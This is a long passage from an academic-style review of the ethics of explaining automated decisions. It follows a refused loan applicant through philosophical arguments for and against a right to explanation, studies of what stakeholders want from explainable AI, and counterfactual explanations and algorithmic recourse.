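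An institution therefore need not explain every decision, as long as it could if asked. Often it can explain the system as a whole instead. Citizens need to know what rules the system applies, whether its data are proper evidence, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a tiny change in the data would have reversed a result. They also need to know who made the important choices and who authorised them. If publishing this would let people game the system, the institution can explain it in confidence to the public's representatives. A financial supervisor, for example, could examine the bank's formula in confidence.

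The argument is weaker for private lending than for courts or welfare offices. Lazar thinks companies that govern on the public's behalf, such as online platforms that enforce copyright law, must meet much the same standards as the state. But most companies only exercise market power that the public permits. They must be able to show that they have this permission, but the procedural standards may not apply to them. A bank deciding on loans looks like one of these companies, unless one agrees with Vredenburgh that people have too little choice about borrowing.

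### The symmetry thesis

Both arguments apply to human officials as well as to software. This point is central to Jongepier and Keymolen's (2022) position in *Explanation and Agency*. According to their *symmetry thesis*, nobody has a special reason to demand an explanation just because a machine made the decision. They imagine an overworked doctor who phones a patient and tells him he has heart problems and needs surgery, but explains nothing. The patient has as much right to complain as if a program had told him. People also happily let software choose their music or their route to work without asking for reasons.

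Defenders of a right to explanation also argue that no decision is purely automated. Engineers choose the data and the thresholds, managers buy the system, and someone decides how much to rely on it. The right lets the affected person make these people answer for their choices.

Jongepier and Keymolen base the right itself on *deliberative agency*, the ability to form judgments and act on plans for one's own reasons. Exercising this ability takes knowledge. For example, a patient who has no idea of his chances of recovery cannot properly decide whether to have an operation. They compare withholding such knowledge with lying. A man who lends money on a false promise of repayment thinks he is making a loan but is actually giving his money away, so he never really chose what he did.

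On one account, a claim to explanation must meet two minimum conditions. Some person or institution must be responsible for the missing knowledge, and the knowledge must bear on something important to the individual's goals or way of life. People usually want reasons that could justify a decision, and an account of its causes will not satisfy them.

These conditions still cover many cases. Jongepier and Keymolen mention that people want to know why a partner has left them, but few would say that they have a right to know. Lazar makes an exception for deeply personal relationships. Jongepier and Keymolen avoid concluding that the partner owes an explanation by calling their conditions necessary but not sufficient, so they do not explain how a bank differs from a partner. On Vredenburgh's account, the difference is that a bank belongs to a system of institutions that people cannot avoid. The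 symmetry thesis is therefore most convincing when combined with her limit on which institutions owe explanations.

### Whether the reasons exist

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, agrees that people have good grounds for wanting explanations, but objects that those grounds often require something an automated system cannot provide. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused him a mortgage because of his short loan history. This may be all he needs to do better next time. To judge whether the refusal was fair, he also has to know why loan history counts. A long history may indicate that someone borrows responsibly, or it may only correlate with being well off, in which case the lender is making inequality worse.

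Taylor sees three obstacles to explaining an automated decision to the person affected. First, it may be impossible to identify which factors made a difference in a complex model. Second, even if they can be identified, a program has no reasons in the human sense, so demanding them is like asking a cloud to explain why it rained on you. Third, institutions would bear the burden of far more scrutiny than bank managers faced in the past. She therefore recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. On this view, a system that consistently favours the rich or hampers social mobility can be condemned regardless of how it works internally.

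Jongepier and Keymolen make the good reply that nobody designed the cloud, whereas somebody at the bank decided to deduct a point for a missed payment and can say why. Taylor anticipates this and answers that companies usually conceal their reasons too. But companies can disclose their reasons, and a right to explanation is largely meant to make them do so.

The reply is less effective when the bank uses a neural network. The bank can explain why it uses the network, perhaps because it predicts defaults well, but not why the network gives weight to a particular pattern. An applicant who suspects that his loan history is being used as a proxy for wealth could not learn from this explanation whether he is right. Taylor's objection succeeds in this case, and defenders of the right have to agree with Vredenburgh that the bank should not use such a model for loans.

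Judging outcomes has limits too, and Taylor admits she has not worked out how well it would protect fairness and autonomy. Statistics on thousands of loans may show that a bank treats one group badly, but they will not reveal a false entry in one person's file. Lending outcomes are also hard to measure because a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) argues that even people who care only about outcomes have a reason to want explanations. An accurate system does not guarantee good decisions, because its users may reject good advice or follow bad advice, and they find it harder to correct mistakes without knowing its reasoning. He concedes that this reason disappears wherever an opaque system leads to better results. He also acknowledges that current explanation methods have mostly failed to improve decisions,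 so his argument supports better explanations more than it supports the existing ones.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) propose replacing explanation with justification. They distinguish motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of an act. They think an explanation should provide motivating reasons, and that methods such as LIME cannot extract these from a black box. LIME would fit a different simple model to each applicant, so a refused applicant would get a rationalisation of the refusal. But people can still give normative reasons for using a system, for example by defending the way it distributes donated organs. They argue that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without an explanation.

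To show that understanding does not produce trust, they imagine a perfectly transparent program for allocating organs that disadvantages patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood the program would trust it less, but they would be right to, and they could object only because they could see the rule. The example is therefore a good argument for explanation as a check on power. Vredenburgh's normative explanations also consist of reasons for a rule, but they have to state the rule the institution actually applies. Without that requirement, a bank could offer an excellent justification for a policy it does not follow.

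### Rare mistakes and other remedies

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue against such a right. They consider three things it might cover: a specific bureaucratic decision, the reasons citizens owe one another in public life, and the workings of a whole automated system. They argue that in most cases the right would be unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or not the best way to secure what people care about. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would reveal an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

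In the loan example, if every applicant could inspect their payment record and have errors corrected before the bank scored them, they would have less need for an explanation afterwards, and perhaps none. This objection makes it harder to show that a right to explanation meets Vredenburgh's requirement that a right must protect people better than the alternatives do.

The rarity of unjustified refusals is a weaker reason to reject the right. Most defendants may never need an appeal court, but everyone benefits from having one, because nobody knows in advance whose trial will go wrong. Likewise, an applicant cannot tell whether his refusal was unjustified until he knows why the bank turned him down. Lazar's version of the duty also limits the burden on institutions, since they only have to be able to explain themselves on request.

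Other remedies often depend on explanations. An ombudsman who investigates a refusal has to find out how the bank reached it. This supports a duty to explain the decision to somebody, though not necessarily to the applicant. Behm's case suggests that the applicant should hear something too, because an ombudsman can do little for people who do not realise they have a complaint.

Karlan and Kugelberg also object that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions elsewhere in social and natural science policy. A government may plan flood defences with a model that few residents could follow, and hardly anyone says each resident has a right to an explanation. One difference is that planning flood defences does not involve judging anyone's conduct or record, so residents have no personal facts to correct. The objection applies to those who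 want a right against automated decisions alone, not to Vredenburgh or Jongepier and Keymolen, whose arguments also cover human decisions.

### Accuracy when nobody can fix the criteria

Cordasco and Véliz (*Journal of Business Ethics*, 2026) question whether informed self-advocacy can support a general right to explanation. They point out that an explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it independently. They argue that both qualities conflict with accuracy in *open-ended* decisions, where the decision-maker cannot set the right criteria in advance and has to discover them.

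An experienced committee choosing the head of a research laboratory may recognise promise in a candidate that it could not have described beforehand. If it has to give reasons that an outsider can verify, it may fall back on counting publications and choose a worse candidate. Cordasco and Véliz think a similar trade-off applies to AI systems. They conclude that a general duty to give full explanations would make decisions worse, so the interest in self-advocacy cannot justify that duty by itself. Where organisations do owe such explanations, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust.

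Buijsman notes that studies comparing models have not found more explainable ones to be consistently less accurate. But some of those studies concern tasks such as fraud detection, where the target is fairly well defined, so they do not settle whether the same holds for open-ended decisions. A better reply is that accuracy is hard to establish in such decisions. If nobody can say beforehand what makes a good laboratory head, it is hard to show that the committee's unexplained choice was the accurate one. It is a lot to ask the rejected candidates to take the committee's word for it.

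The objection also does not apply to many decisions. A lender knows it wants borrowers who repay, and the bank in the loan example has fixed its criteria in advance. Explaining the bank's formula does not make the score less accurate. Cordasco and Véliz show that the duty to explain should vary with the type of decision, and that an employer may owe a rejected candidate less detail than a bank owes a loan applicant.

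### Whether machines face a double standard

Critics of these demands often object that people are also unreliable at explaining their own decisions. The philosopher Alex John London, whose argument Buijsman discusses, adds that doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. Babic and colleagues give the example of paracetamol, which patients have trusted for decades although researchers still do not fully understand how it works. It seems unfair to reject an accurate program for being hard to explain when people accept the same problem in doctors and drugs.

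The charge of a double standard is fair if the demand is for a program's complete inner workings, since nobody expects a loan officer to explain how her brain works. But Lazar points out that institutions can explain human decisions without examining anyone's mind. They can say what procedure the officer followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she gave and whether she had the authority to decide. Asking for the same information about a decision made with software applies the same standard to both.

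The comparison with medicine also leaves out why patients accept treatments they don't understand. Researchers can test a treatment in randomised trials, patients have grounds for trusting their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same result. Lazar notes that these assurances are often missing where institutions use AI to exercise power. A bank and an applicant, for instance, have partly opposed interests.

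There may even be grounds for stricter requirements on algorithms than on people. Vredenburgh thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict, partly because she considers that explanations of algorithms take few resources to produce, which is doubtful for large neural networks. Scale is a better reason, since a flaw in a widely used credit score can harm far more applicants than one prejudiced loan officer can. This reason is consistent with the symmetry thesis, because a human official whose instructions reached as many people would have to meet the same requirements.

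Taylor's worry about unprecedented scrutiny is then a weaker objection. If bank managers used to refuse loans without giving reasons, the consistent response may be to raise the standard for managers rather than lower it for software.

### When an explanation is useful at all

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, concludes that post hoc explanations of single outputs have no ethical value. His argument depends on whether people can verify the output in some other way. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can take a biopsy, and the biopsy result matters far more than which edge pattern the program detected. An explanation might still give researchers a new idea about skin cancer, but the patient does not need it.

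The biopsy example doesn't account for outputs that can be verified but that nobody has a reason to verify. Doctors are likely to test the moles that a program flags, but if they leave the others alone, they may never discover a cancer that the program missed.

Robbins thinks reasons are most needed when an output cannot be checked independently. One example is the label "good candidate", because members of a hiring committee can reasonably disagree about what "good" means, and even a successful employee may not have been the best person available. Another is a loan refusal, since a loan officer who sees only the refusal has no basis for endorsing or rejecting it. But he doubts that a post hoc explanation would help her, because the model may have found patterns that humans cannot put into words, including combinations of facts that stand in for race. He compares this to asking outsiders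 to guess a hiring committee's reasons from only the applications and the name of the winner.

Robbins's claim that such explanations *never* have ethical value is too strong. An explanation that exposed an obviously improper factor would give the officer a reason to investigate, even if it left out much else. But she might take an explanation that showed no improper factor as proof that nothing was wrong. Robbins advises avoiding black boxes wherever people need to understand the decision, which is close to what Rudin recommends on technical grounds.

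### What the refused applicant would receive

Suppose the missed payment on the applicant's record is an error, as he told the loan officer. The positions differ on what the bank would owe him and on whether providing it would reveal the error.

| Position | What the bank owes | Would the error come to light? |
|---|---|---|
| Vredenburgh | The scoring rules, the reasons for them and access to a free expert | Yes, if he or the expert can see his file |
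| Lazar | An account of the system that citizens or their representatives can check | Not from that account alone |
| Jongepier and Keymolen | Reasons from a responsible person, if the loan matters to his plans | Probably, because the missed payment is one of the reasons |
| Taylor | Acceptable outcomes across all applicants | Not from the outcomes alone |
| Babic and colleagues | A sound ethical justification for using the score | Not from the justification alone |
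| Karlan and Kugelberg | Usually no explanation | Only if another safeguard catches it or his case is one of the exceptions |
| Cordasco and Véliz | Whatever legality, fairness and trust require | Yes, if fairness includes letting him check the facts |
| Robbins | A readable model in place of a black box | Yes, once someone compares the score with his file |

With a formula this short, the bank could easily satisfy every position in the table. The disagreement becomes serious if the bank switches to a neural network. By Vredenburgh's argument, using the network might then be impermissible, while Taylor would allow it as long as the results were good.

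Buijsman suggests how an institution could keep an opaque system and still explain the decisions people are likely to dispute. He describes a health insurer whose software pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to an employee, who evaluates them without AI. A bank could approve its strongest applications in the same way and have a loan officer judge the others. Rejected applicants would then get their reasons from the person who refused them. This works only if the officer judges each application on its own merits. If she knows that the software has already approved the strongest ones, she may assume that the rest are bad risks.

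## What different stakeholders say they want

A refused loan applicant may want to know something other than what the bank is obliged to tell him, and the loan officer and the bank have their own wishes. Researchers have studied what stakeholders want by collecting the benefits that publications promise from explanations and by sorting stakeholders into groups with presumed needs, but fewer have asked people directly.

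### From an explanation to a satisfied wish

Langer and colleagues found more than 100 peer-reviewed publications that present explainable AI as indispensable for something stakeholders want. They extracted 29 such desiderata, including accuracy, fairness, privacy and legal compliance. Most publications only asserted these benefits. The review lists 67 publications that claimed a benefit for appropriate trust without testing it, and 11 that tested it. Of these 11, two found a benefit, three had mixed results and six were inconclusive. None of the listed publications had tested whether explanations help people give informed consent.

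The review also matches each desideratum to the stakeholders who hold it. When a publication didn't name any stakeholders, Langer and colleagues mostly relied on common sense. They assign 13 desiderata to users but only three specifically to affected people: fairness, morality and informed consent. They assign privacy only to users, although a loan applicant's payment record is also private. The ability to challenge a decision isn't on the list. The list is weak evidence of what applicants want, because it records what researchers had thought of promising them.

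Langer and colleagues also propose a model in which an explanation method produces information, the information helps a person understand the system, and this understanding affects whether a desideratum is satisfied. In the loan example, the method is feature attribution and the information is the table of points. From the table, the applicant learns that debt accounts for half the gap between him and the average applicant. Context influences both how much a person understands and how far that understanding helps. A loan officer with a queue of customers may learn less from the same table than a colleague with more time, and a high-stakes decision may require deeper understanding.

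The model helps identify why an explanation failed. If the applicant still can't tell whether the refusal was fair, the method may have produced wrong figures, or he may have misread correct ones. He may also have understood the figures, but figures about one refusal can't show whether it was fair.

Langer and colleagues distinguish between whether a system has a desired property (the substantial facet of a desideratum) and whether a person can tell if it does (the epistemic facet). An explanation can help the applicant judge whether the score is fair, but it doesn't make the score fairer. With trust, an explanation can even improve the epistemic facet while weakening the substantial one, because a loan officer who learns where the score tends to fail can better judge whether to trust it and may then trust it less. A bank that adds explanations to win acceptance may therefore not get it.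 In an earlier experiment that the review describes, extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but reduced acceptance.

Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, collect more than 40 desiderata and argue against treating them as separate items of equal rank, because some depend on others. Trust and accountability, for example, depend on faithful explanations. For each desideratum, they also ask whether satisfying it would mean changing the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the people involved or an institution. Fairness is mainly a property of the system, so a lender can't fix a biased score by redesigning the screen that explains it.

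Zhang and colleagues diagram what a mandatory legal audit requires. Legal compliance depends on fairness, privacy and other properties of the system, and these depend in turn on whether the auditors can understand it. The second dependency is about what auditors need in order to establish that a score is fair, since a score can be fair even if nobody understands it. This corresponds to Langer and colleagues' epistemic facet. Zhang and colleagues also report that understandability still lacks a precise definition. That is a serious gap, because every benefit in Langer and colleagues' model depends on understanding. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their diagrams rest on their own judgment and that other experts might draw them differently.

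### Sorting people by role, knowledge or goal

Langer and colleagues' five classes are based on people's relation to the system. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) instead distinguish four communities with different motives. Developers want to test and improve their applications, theorists want to understand how neural networks work, and ethicists want assurances of fairness and accountability. The fourth, users, includes everyone involved in a process that the system affects. In the paper's example of an insurance company, the employee who operates the tool, the company's director and its clients are all users.

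The category of "users" is too broad for questions about power, because a director and a client may want opposite things from the same explanation. Preece and colleagues observe that developers, theorists and ethicists write most of the literature on explainability, and that users generally don't contribute to it.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) classifies people by what they know and what they are trying to achieve, rather than by their role. Two loan officers with the same goal could need different explanations if one has studied statistics and the other has spent 20 years judging small businesses.

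In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) combine these approaches. They distinguish developers, operators, validators and subjects, and describe each group by its goal, technical knowledge and knowledge of the field. Doctors and bankers are operators, who know their field well but have little technical knowledge. Auditors are validators, who have moderate knowledge of both. Patients and customers are subjects, who have little knowledge of either.

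| Classification | What it sorts people by | Where the refused applicant belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | Relation to the system | Affected people, apart from the loan officer and the bank |
| Preece and colleagues | Community and motive | Users, along with the loan officer and the bank's director |
| *Beyond Expertise and Roles* | Knowledge and goals | No fixed class |
| Dhar and colleagues | Goal and two kinds of knowledge | Subjects, with little knowledge of lending or AI |

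The last description is accurate but incomplete, because the applicant knows something that nobody at the bank does. He was changing banks in March and says he paid on time. If the bank writes its letter for someone who knows very little, it may leave out the one detail he could correct.

Dhar and colleagues recognize that choosing a recipient for an explanation leaves others out. They imagine a hospital program that predicts which patients with heart failure will be readmitted within 30 days. The obvious recipient is the clinician, who has to act on the warning, so the design gives her a chart of the factors behind it and gives the patient nothing. They call this pattern *epistemic inequality*, in which developers and auditors receive detailed tools while the people with the most at stake receive vague reasons.

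*Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes IBM's AI Explainability 360 demonstration, which explains loan decisions on separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. Each screen is more complex than the last. A simple screen can help customers, but those who want more detail should be able to open the other two, so that the bank doesn't decide for them how much they want to know.

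### What the lender would rather not say

The bank wants to keep its score hard to game and to avoid disputes, and both wishes conflict with the applicant's wish for a full explanation. Langer and colleagues describe a similar conflict in hiring, where explaining a low test score might help candidates game the test and make it useless.

Suppose the bank counts only the debts in its records on the day of the application. An applicant who knew the formula could borrow €5,000 from his brother and pay off half his €10,000 debt. His score would rise from 2 to 6 − 1.5 − 1 = 3.5, and the bank would approve the loan even though he owed as much as before. If many applicants did this, the score would predict repayment less accurately. The bank therefore has a legitimate reason to keep the exact weights secret.

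The risk of applicants gaming the score doesn't justify withholding the payment missed in March, because an applicant can't change the past. The bank may still prefer not to mention the payment, because doing so invites a dispute.

Langer and colleagues point out that a desideratum may lack a moral or legal justification, as when a driver wants a self-driving car to put his own survival first. The bank's wish to avoid disputes seems to be another such case, at least when avoiding them would keep an error hidden. Distinguishing between the bank's two wishes resolves much of the conflict, but without the weights, the applicant still can't check the arithmetic or work out for himself how much more income he would need.

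### Asking people for their questions

One way to find out what people want from an explanation is to ask what questions they have. For *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists who worked on AI products. As a prompt, they used a *question bank*, a list of typical questions users might ask, based partly on what explanation algorithms can answer. They later published an extended version.

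State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, used question types that go back to this study to choose explanations of a credit refusal. Applied to the loan example, the types look like this:

| Question type | Example | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the bank score applicants? | The formula or another global explanation |
| Why | Why did I get 2 points? | A feature attribution |
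| Why not | Why didn't you approve my loan? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to be that | What would I need to change? | A counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | I was approved, so how much more debt could I have had? | A rule that gives the limits |
| Data, performance and output | What records do you use, how often is the score wrong, and what do you do with it? | Plain facts about the system |

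The list helps designers because each question points to a kind of explanation. *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) turns this idea into a design method that begins by asking intended users for their questions. The researchers tried it with nine doctors and research nurses, interviewing each for 45 to 60 minutes about a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. Participants raised some questions unprompted, which suggests that the interviewers didn't supply them. But at least one participant worked for the company and had extensive experience with AI systems, so the questions may not be the ones an ordinary nurse would ask.

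The question bank has its own bias. Liao and colleagues interviewed people who design products, and they could report users' wishes only at second hand. The list also starts from questions that algorithms can answer, so it may miss others that users have.

A study in Austria shows that such a list can miss information people want. In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) offered 43 people without technical knowledge of AI 36 explanations of a system for scoring job-seekers, each a question and short answer on a sheet of paper. The researchers divided the explanations into data, system details, usage and context, with context covering the system's purpose and who was responsible for it. Participants started with one sheet from each category and could ask for more. They asked for context most often, and it was the only category from which every group and every individual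 requested something. None of the question types in the table covers who decided to use a system or who is responsible for it.

### Engineers, and people who can do without explanations

Organisations have mostly used explanations to help their own engineers find faults in models, and the explanations have seldom reached the people whom the models affect. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) bases this finding on interviews with roughly 30 people from about 20 organisations, which dealt with explanations already in use. An earlier, secondary round of about 20 interviews covered the needs of data scientists in technology and financial companies who weren't yet using explanation tools. An old suspicion about expert systems was that explanations meant for end users were more useful to developers. This seems to hold for machine learning as well.

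Many professionals who work with AI don't seem to miss explanations much. Hoffman and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, for 23 minutes on average. All had postgraduate degrees, and 16 were men. The researchers expected everyone to want explanations, and better ones than they usually got, but only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones. Several didn't care how their systems worked. The result is more striking because the consent form had described AI systems as black boxes whose workings nobody can see.

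Interviewees who did want to understand a system often wanted to investigate it themselves rather than receive a finished explanation. They wanted to know what data the developers had trained it on and whether those data resembled their own. They also wanted to see it handle unusual cases, or to change an input and watch what happened. One interviewee, who had to present results to a commander, said that he "poked around" in a tool to find out how it worked, compared its answers with his own analysis, and didn't use it if he couldn't understand it. Hoffman and colleagues call the usual approach "spoon feeding", because it assumes that a user receives an explanation, understands it and then performs better. They argue that people have to work out an explanation for themselves, and that a good system helps them do so.

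Many interviewees also wanted access to people. They sat down with developers, asked colleagues or watched YouTube videos. Some based their trust on the person or company behind a system, and one complained that contractors "promise us the world". A bank could give its loan officers the name of someone who understands the score, which might be more useful than another chart.

Ehsan and Riedl's idea of showing users how colleagues had responded to a recommendation fits these answers. Ehsan, Liao and colleagues developed it in *Expanding Explainability* (2021), based on interviews with 29 people who use or build AI systems. They showed participants an imagined sales tool that recommended a price and listed who had received earlier recommendations, what they had done, when and why. The researchers call this *social transparency*. Participants thought it could help them judge when to rely on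 the AI, but they worried about privacy and about simply following the group. They had never used the tool, so the interviews can't show whether it would improve anyone's decisions.

What professionals want from explanations also depends on their responsibilities. Hoffman and colleagues' interviewees spoke more often about what other people needed to understand than about their own needs, partly because some had to explain a system to someone else. People with different job titles sometimes wanted the same explanation, and nearly all the interviewees had held more than one role. This supports classifying people by their goals rather than their titles, although interviews with 18 well-educated professionals can't establish how common any wish is.

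### Judging a system and judging one decision

The job-seeker study shows what laypeople do with detailed explanations. It concerned a scoring system that a private company developed for Austria's public employment agency between 2015 and 2021. The system estimated each person's chance of finding work from facts such as age, education, nationality and work history. Job counsellors would have used the score to choose support measures, and could have overruled it if they gave a reason. The agency put the project on hold over privacy objections before using the system on anyone.

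Schmude and colleagues asked eight groups and 12 individuals to decide whether the agency should use the system. Participants read a mock newspaper article with arguments on both sides, then voted before and after studying the explanations. Some changed their minds when they saw the weights. In one group of four, a social counsellor who had favoured the system objected that it preferred men to women and counted caring duties only against women. Two others also switched from yes to no, and the fourth had opposed the system from the start. Another group compared two fictional job-seekers. The system gave Schifteh, who had a degree and would be working in IT, a 30% chance of employment, and gave Martin, a cleaner with only compulsory schooling, a 52% chance.

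In the end, seven of the eight groups voted against the system. Individually, 13 of the 43 participants changed their vote, seven from yes to no and six from no to yes, so the number in favour fell only from 14 to 13. Three of those who switched to yes were in a group of retired people who had paid little attention to how the system weighed people's characteristics. One of them explained that the system would no longer affect them.

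Explanations thus gave people reasons to reconsider, but did not shift their views all in the same direction. This is reassuring if the aim is an informed debate, but a problem for an agency that hopes explanations will win support.

State and colleagues studied a single decision instead of a whole system. They contacted about 30 legal experts, nine of whom completed a questionnaire, and conducted six interviews. The questionnaire described a bank that refused a customer credit because a complex model rated the customer high-risk. The experts saw SHAP charts for the whole model and for the individual case, along with counterfactual examples or simple rules. Each saw the same kinds of explanation for a correct refusal and for a mistaken one.

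The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and some thought the charts could mislead people. One interviewee struggled despite having read "a paper or two", which suggests that the average bank customer might struggle too. Among the explanations in the questionnaire, the experts preferred those about the customer's own case to those about the model as a whole, though two interviewees recommended combining both. They also wanted ordinary text alongside the charts, and some asked for the reasons that justified the decision.

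The preference for explanations of the individual case is the opposite of what Hoffman and colleagues heard from professionals, who mostly wanted to know how a system works in general. The two results are compatible, because someone who uses a system every day has to anticipate its next output, while a refused customer has to respond to a decision already made.

One expert thought the counterfactual examples were great for making a customer happy, because they showed how to do better next time, but couldn't see how they would help anyone assess discrimination. An explanation can therefore please the customer and serve the bank without revealing a possible injustice.

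Few of the experts saw this as a conflict of interest. In the questionnaire, none raised concerns about the bank's interests clashing with the customer's. Opinions were more divided in the interviews, where some participants saw little conflict, one saw "conflicts in many dimensions", and others suggested that the bank could benefit from treating customers fairly. But State and colleagues had asked them to answer the questionnaire as the bank's legal consultant, and had designed the scenario on the assumption that the bank gave its explanations voluntarily and truthfully. A lawyer working for the applicant might well have raised more concerns.

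### What a stated wish can show

Interviews are good for finding questions that designers have overlooked. Without them, researchers might not have learned how much laypeople care about who is responsible for a system, or how often professionals would rather talk to a developer than read an explanation. Interviews are a much less reliable guide to what will help. Schmude and colleagues describe research by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay users preferred visual explanations but performed better with text.

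The Austrian participants' preferences also didn't match their performance. Those who worked alone often said they missed hearing other people's views, but they generally did better than the groups on four questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald. Several of them calculated his exact chance of employment, which none of the groups did. Working together did have other benefits, such as exposing people to different opinions.

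People's ratings of their own understanding are also hard to interpret. After studying the explanations, 20 of the 43 participants gave the same rating as before, 12 gave a higher one and 11 a lower one, but in conversation participants said they understood the system better. One said she had rated her understanding "good" both times, but the second "good" was much better informed. Others may have discovered how much they had missed. A bank that judged its letters by asking customers how well they understood them could mistake this kind of progress for failure.

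What people want from an explanation also depends on circumstances. Langer and colleagues cite evidence that people seek more information after an unfavourable outcome, but most of the experts State and colleagues consulted thought a customer should receive the same information whatever the decision. The experts were describing what an explanation should contain, and an applicant who has just received a loan may never read it. Only research on people at work and on real decisions can show what people do with the explanations they request.

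Wanting an explanation doesn't by itself create a duty to give one, as the driver of the self-driving car shows. People can also be owed an explanation they haven't asked for, since an applicant can't ask about an error he doesn't know of.

This research includes few of the people with the most at stake. The interviews described here were mostly with professionals such as designers, engineers, clinicians and lawyers. Only two of Schmude and colleagues' eight groups, with eight members in total, represented the people the system would have scored. These groups had the most trouble with the explanations. One member compared the language to letters from a court, in which she understood every word but not the context. Another said, "I'm too stupid for that." Schmude and colleagues blame the explanations and the group setting, and recommend designing such material with the people it concerns.

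Group discussion may also have hidden what some job-seekers wanted. One group of five voted against the system, but three of its members voted for it in the anonymous ballot afterwards. A researcher who recorded only the group's decision would have misreported what most of them wanted.

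## Whether an explanation lets a person change or challenge a decision

An applicant refused by a bank can try to meet its conditions next time or try to show that it should have approved him already. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, separate these two aims from a third, finding out whether the bank should be using its score at all. Each aim requires different information and different people to do the work.

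*Justification* concerns the model as a whole. Everyone it might affect needs assurance that it is reliable and legitimate, and developers and deployers, who have the data and expertise to test it, bear the burden of proof. With *recourse*, the applicant needs to know what to change and has to make the change himself. Nobody has to prove a mistake, because both sides take the refusal to be correct. With *contestation*, the applicant needs information about a decision already made, and he has to find an error in it that the bank may prefer he didn't find.

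Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence an applicant needs to trigger a review of a decision from the evidence needed to overturn it. They count a decision as contestable if the applicant can get enough information to trigger a review.

### Searching for the smallest change

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a better one next time. Their method reverses the way a model learns. During training, a program keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. To find a counterfactual, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts one person's data, looking for the altered data x′ that make this sum as small as possible:

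λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term penalises outputs that differ from y′, and the second penalises large changes to the data. The program raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The distance d is the total change across all the inputs, each scaled by its typical spread (the median absolute deviation). Adding up changes in this way favours solutions that alter only a few inputs, which are easier to explain. Suppose the typical spreads among the bank's applicants are €10,000 of income, €5,000 of debt and 0.5 missed payments. The refused applicant, who has 2 points and needs 3, could get there by any of these changes:

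| Change | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 more income | 5,000 ÷ 10,000 | 0.5 |
| About €3,333 less debt | 3,333 ÷ 5,000 | 0.67 |
| No missed payment | 1 ÷ 0.5 | 2 |

The search therefore returns the income. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that most research has looked only for the closest alternative of this kind.

The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactuals are produced. In their law-school test, Wachter and colleagues asked what changes would give each of five students an average predicted grade. With unscaled distances, one answer required a past grade average of −1.6. With the scaled distance, the answers left past grades unchanged and changed the entrance-exam score. For both black students, they also changed the student's race to white, which showed that the model's predictions depended on race. The white students'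 counterfactuals left race unchanged, although the same model had produced their predictions, so a counterfactual that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race didn't matter.

### Why people need recourse

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (2020) that people cannot plan their lives without recourse. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family, so one refusal can upset all these plans. The paper cites a New Jersey study in which 42% of people with suspended driving licences reported losing their jobs.

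Venkatasubramanian and Alfano take from the philosopher Philip Pettit the idea of a *robust good*, which provides a benefit across many possible circumstances. A friend, for example, helps you now and would still help if your luck changed. Likewise, a person with recourse can get today's refusal reversed and knows that she could deal with later ones too, so she can make long-term plans without constant worry. They also offer a Kantian argument that human dignity rests on the capacity to choose one's goals and direct one's own life. People need to know what would change a decision in order to use that capacity.

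This argument supports giving people a real ability to change the outcome, which advice alone may not do. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano describe a student who retakes courses to reach the grade required for a computer science degree, then finds a year later that the university has raised the requirement. They also doubt that it is humane to tell a would-be pilot with poor eyesight that he could qualify after risky surgery, since he may blame himself if he declines it. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien conclude in *From Explanation to Recommendation* that recourse is a problem of recommendation rather than explanation. They judge recommendations by the capability approach, an ethical theory concerned with what people are really able to do and be, and a true explanation can fail to meet that standard.

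### When a change in the data is not an available action

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that people cannot simply change a number in their file. They imagine a lender that considers income and length of employment, and an applicant who is told he needs a higher income. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment drops and the lender may refuse him again. If he stays and waits for a raise, both figures improve, so he needs a smaller raise than the lender said.

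Barocas and colleagues also find the scaling of inputs somewhat arbitrary. One lender's data might make a year in the job equivalent to €5,000 of income, while a competitor's data make it equivalent to €10,000, and neither figure reflects how hard the change would be for the applicant. The lender also can't see the rest of the applicant's life, so it may advise him to stay in a job that he needs to leave for better health insurance.

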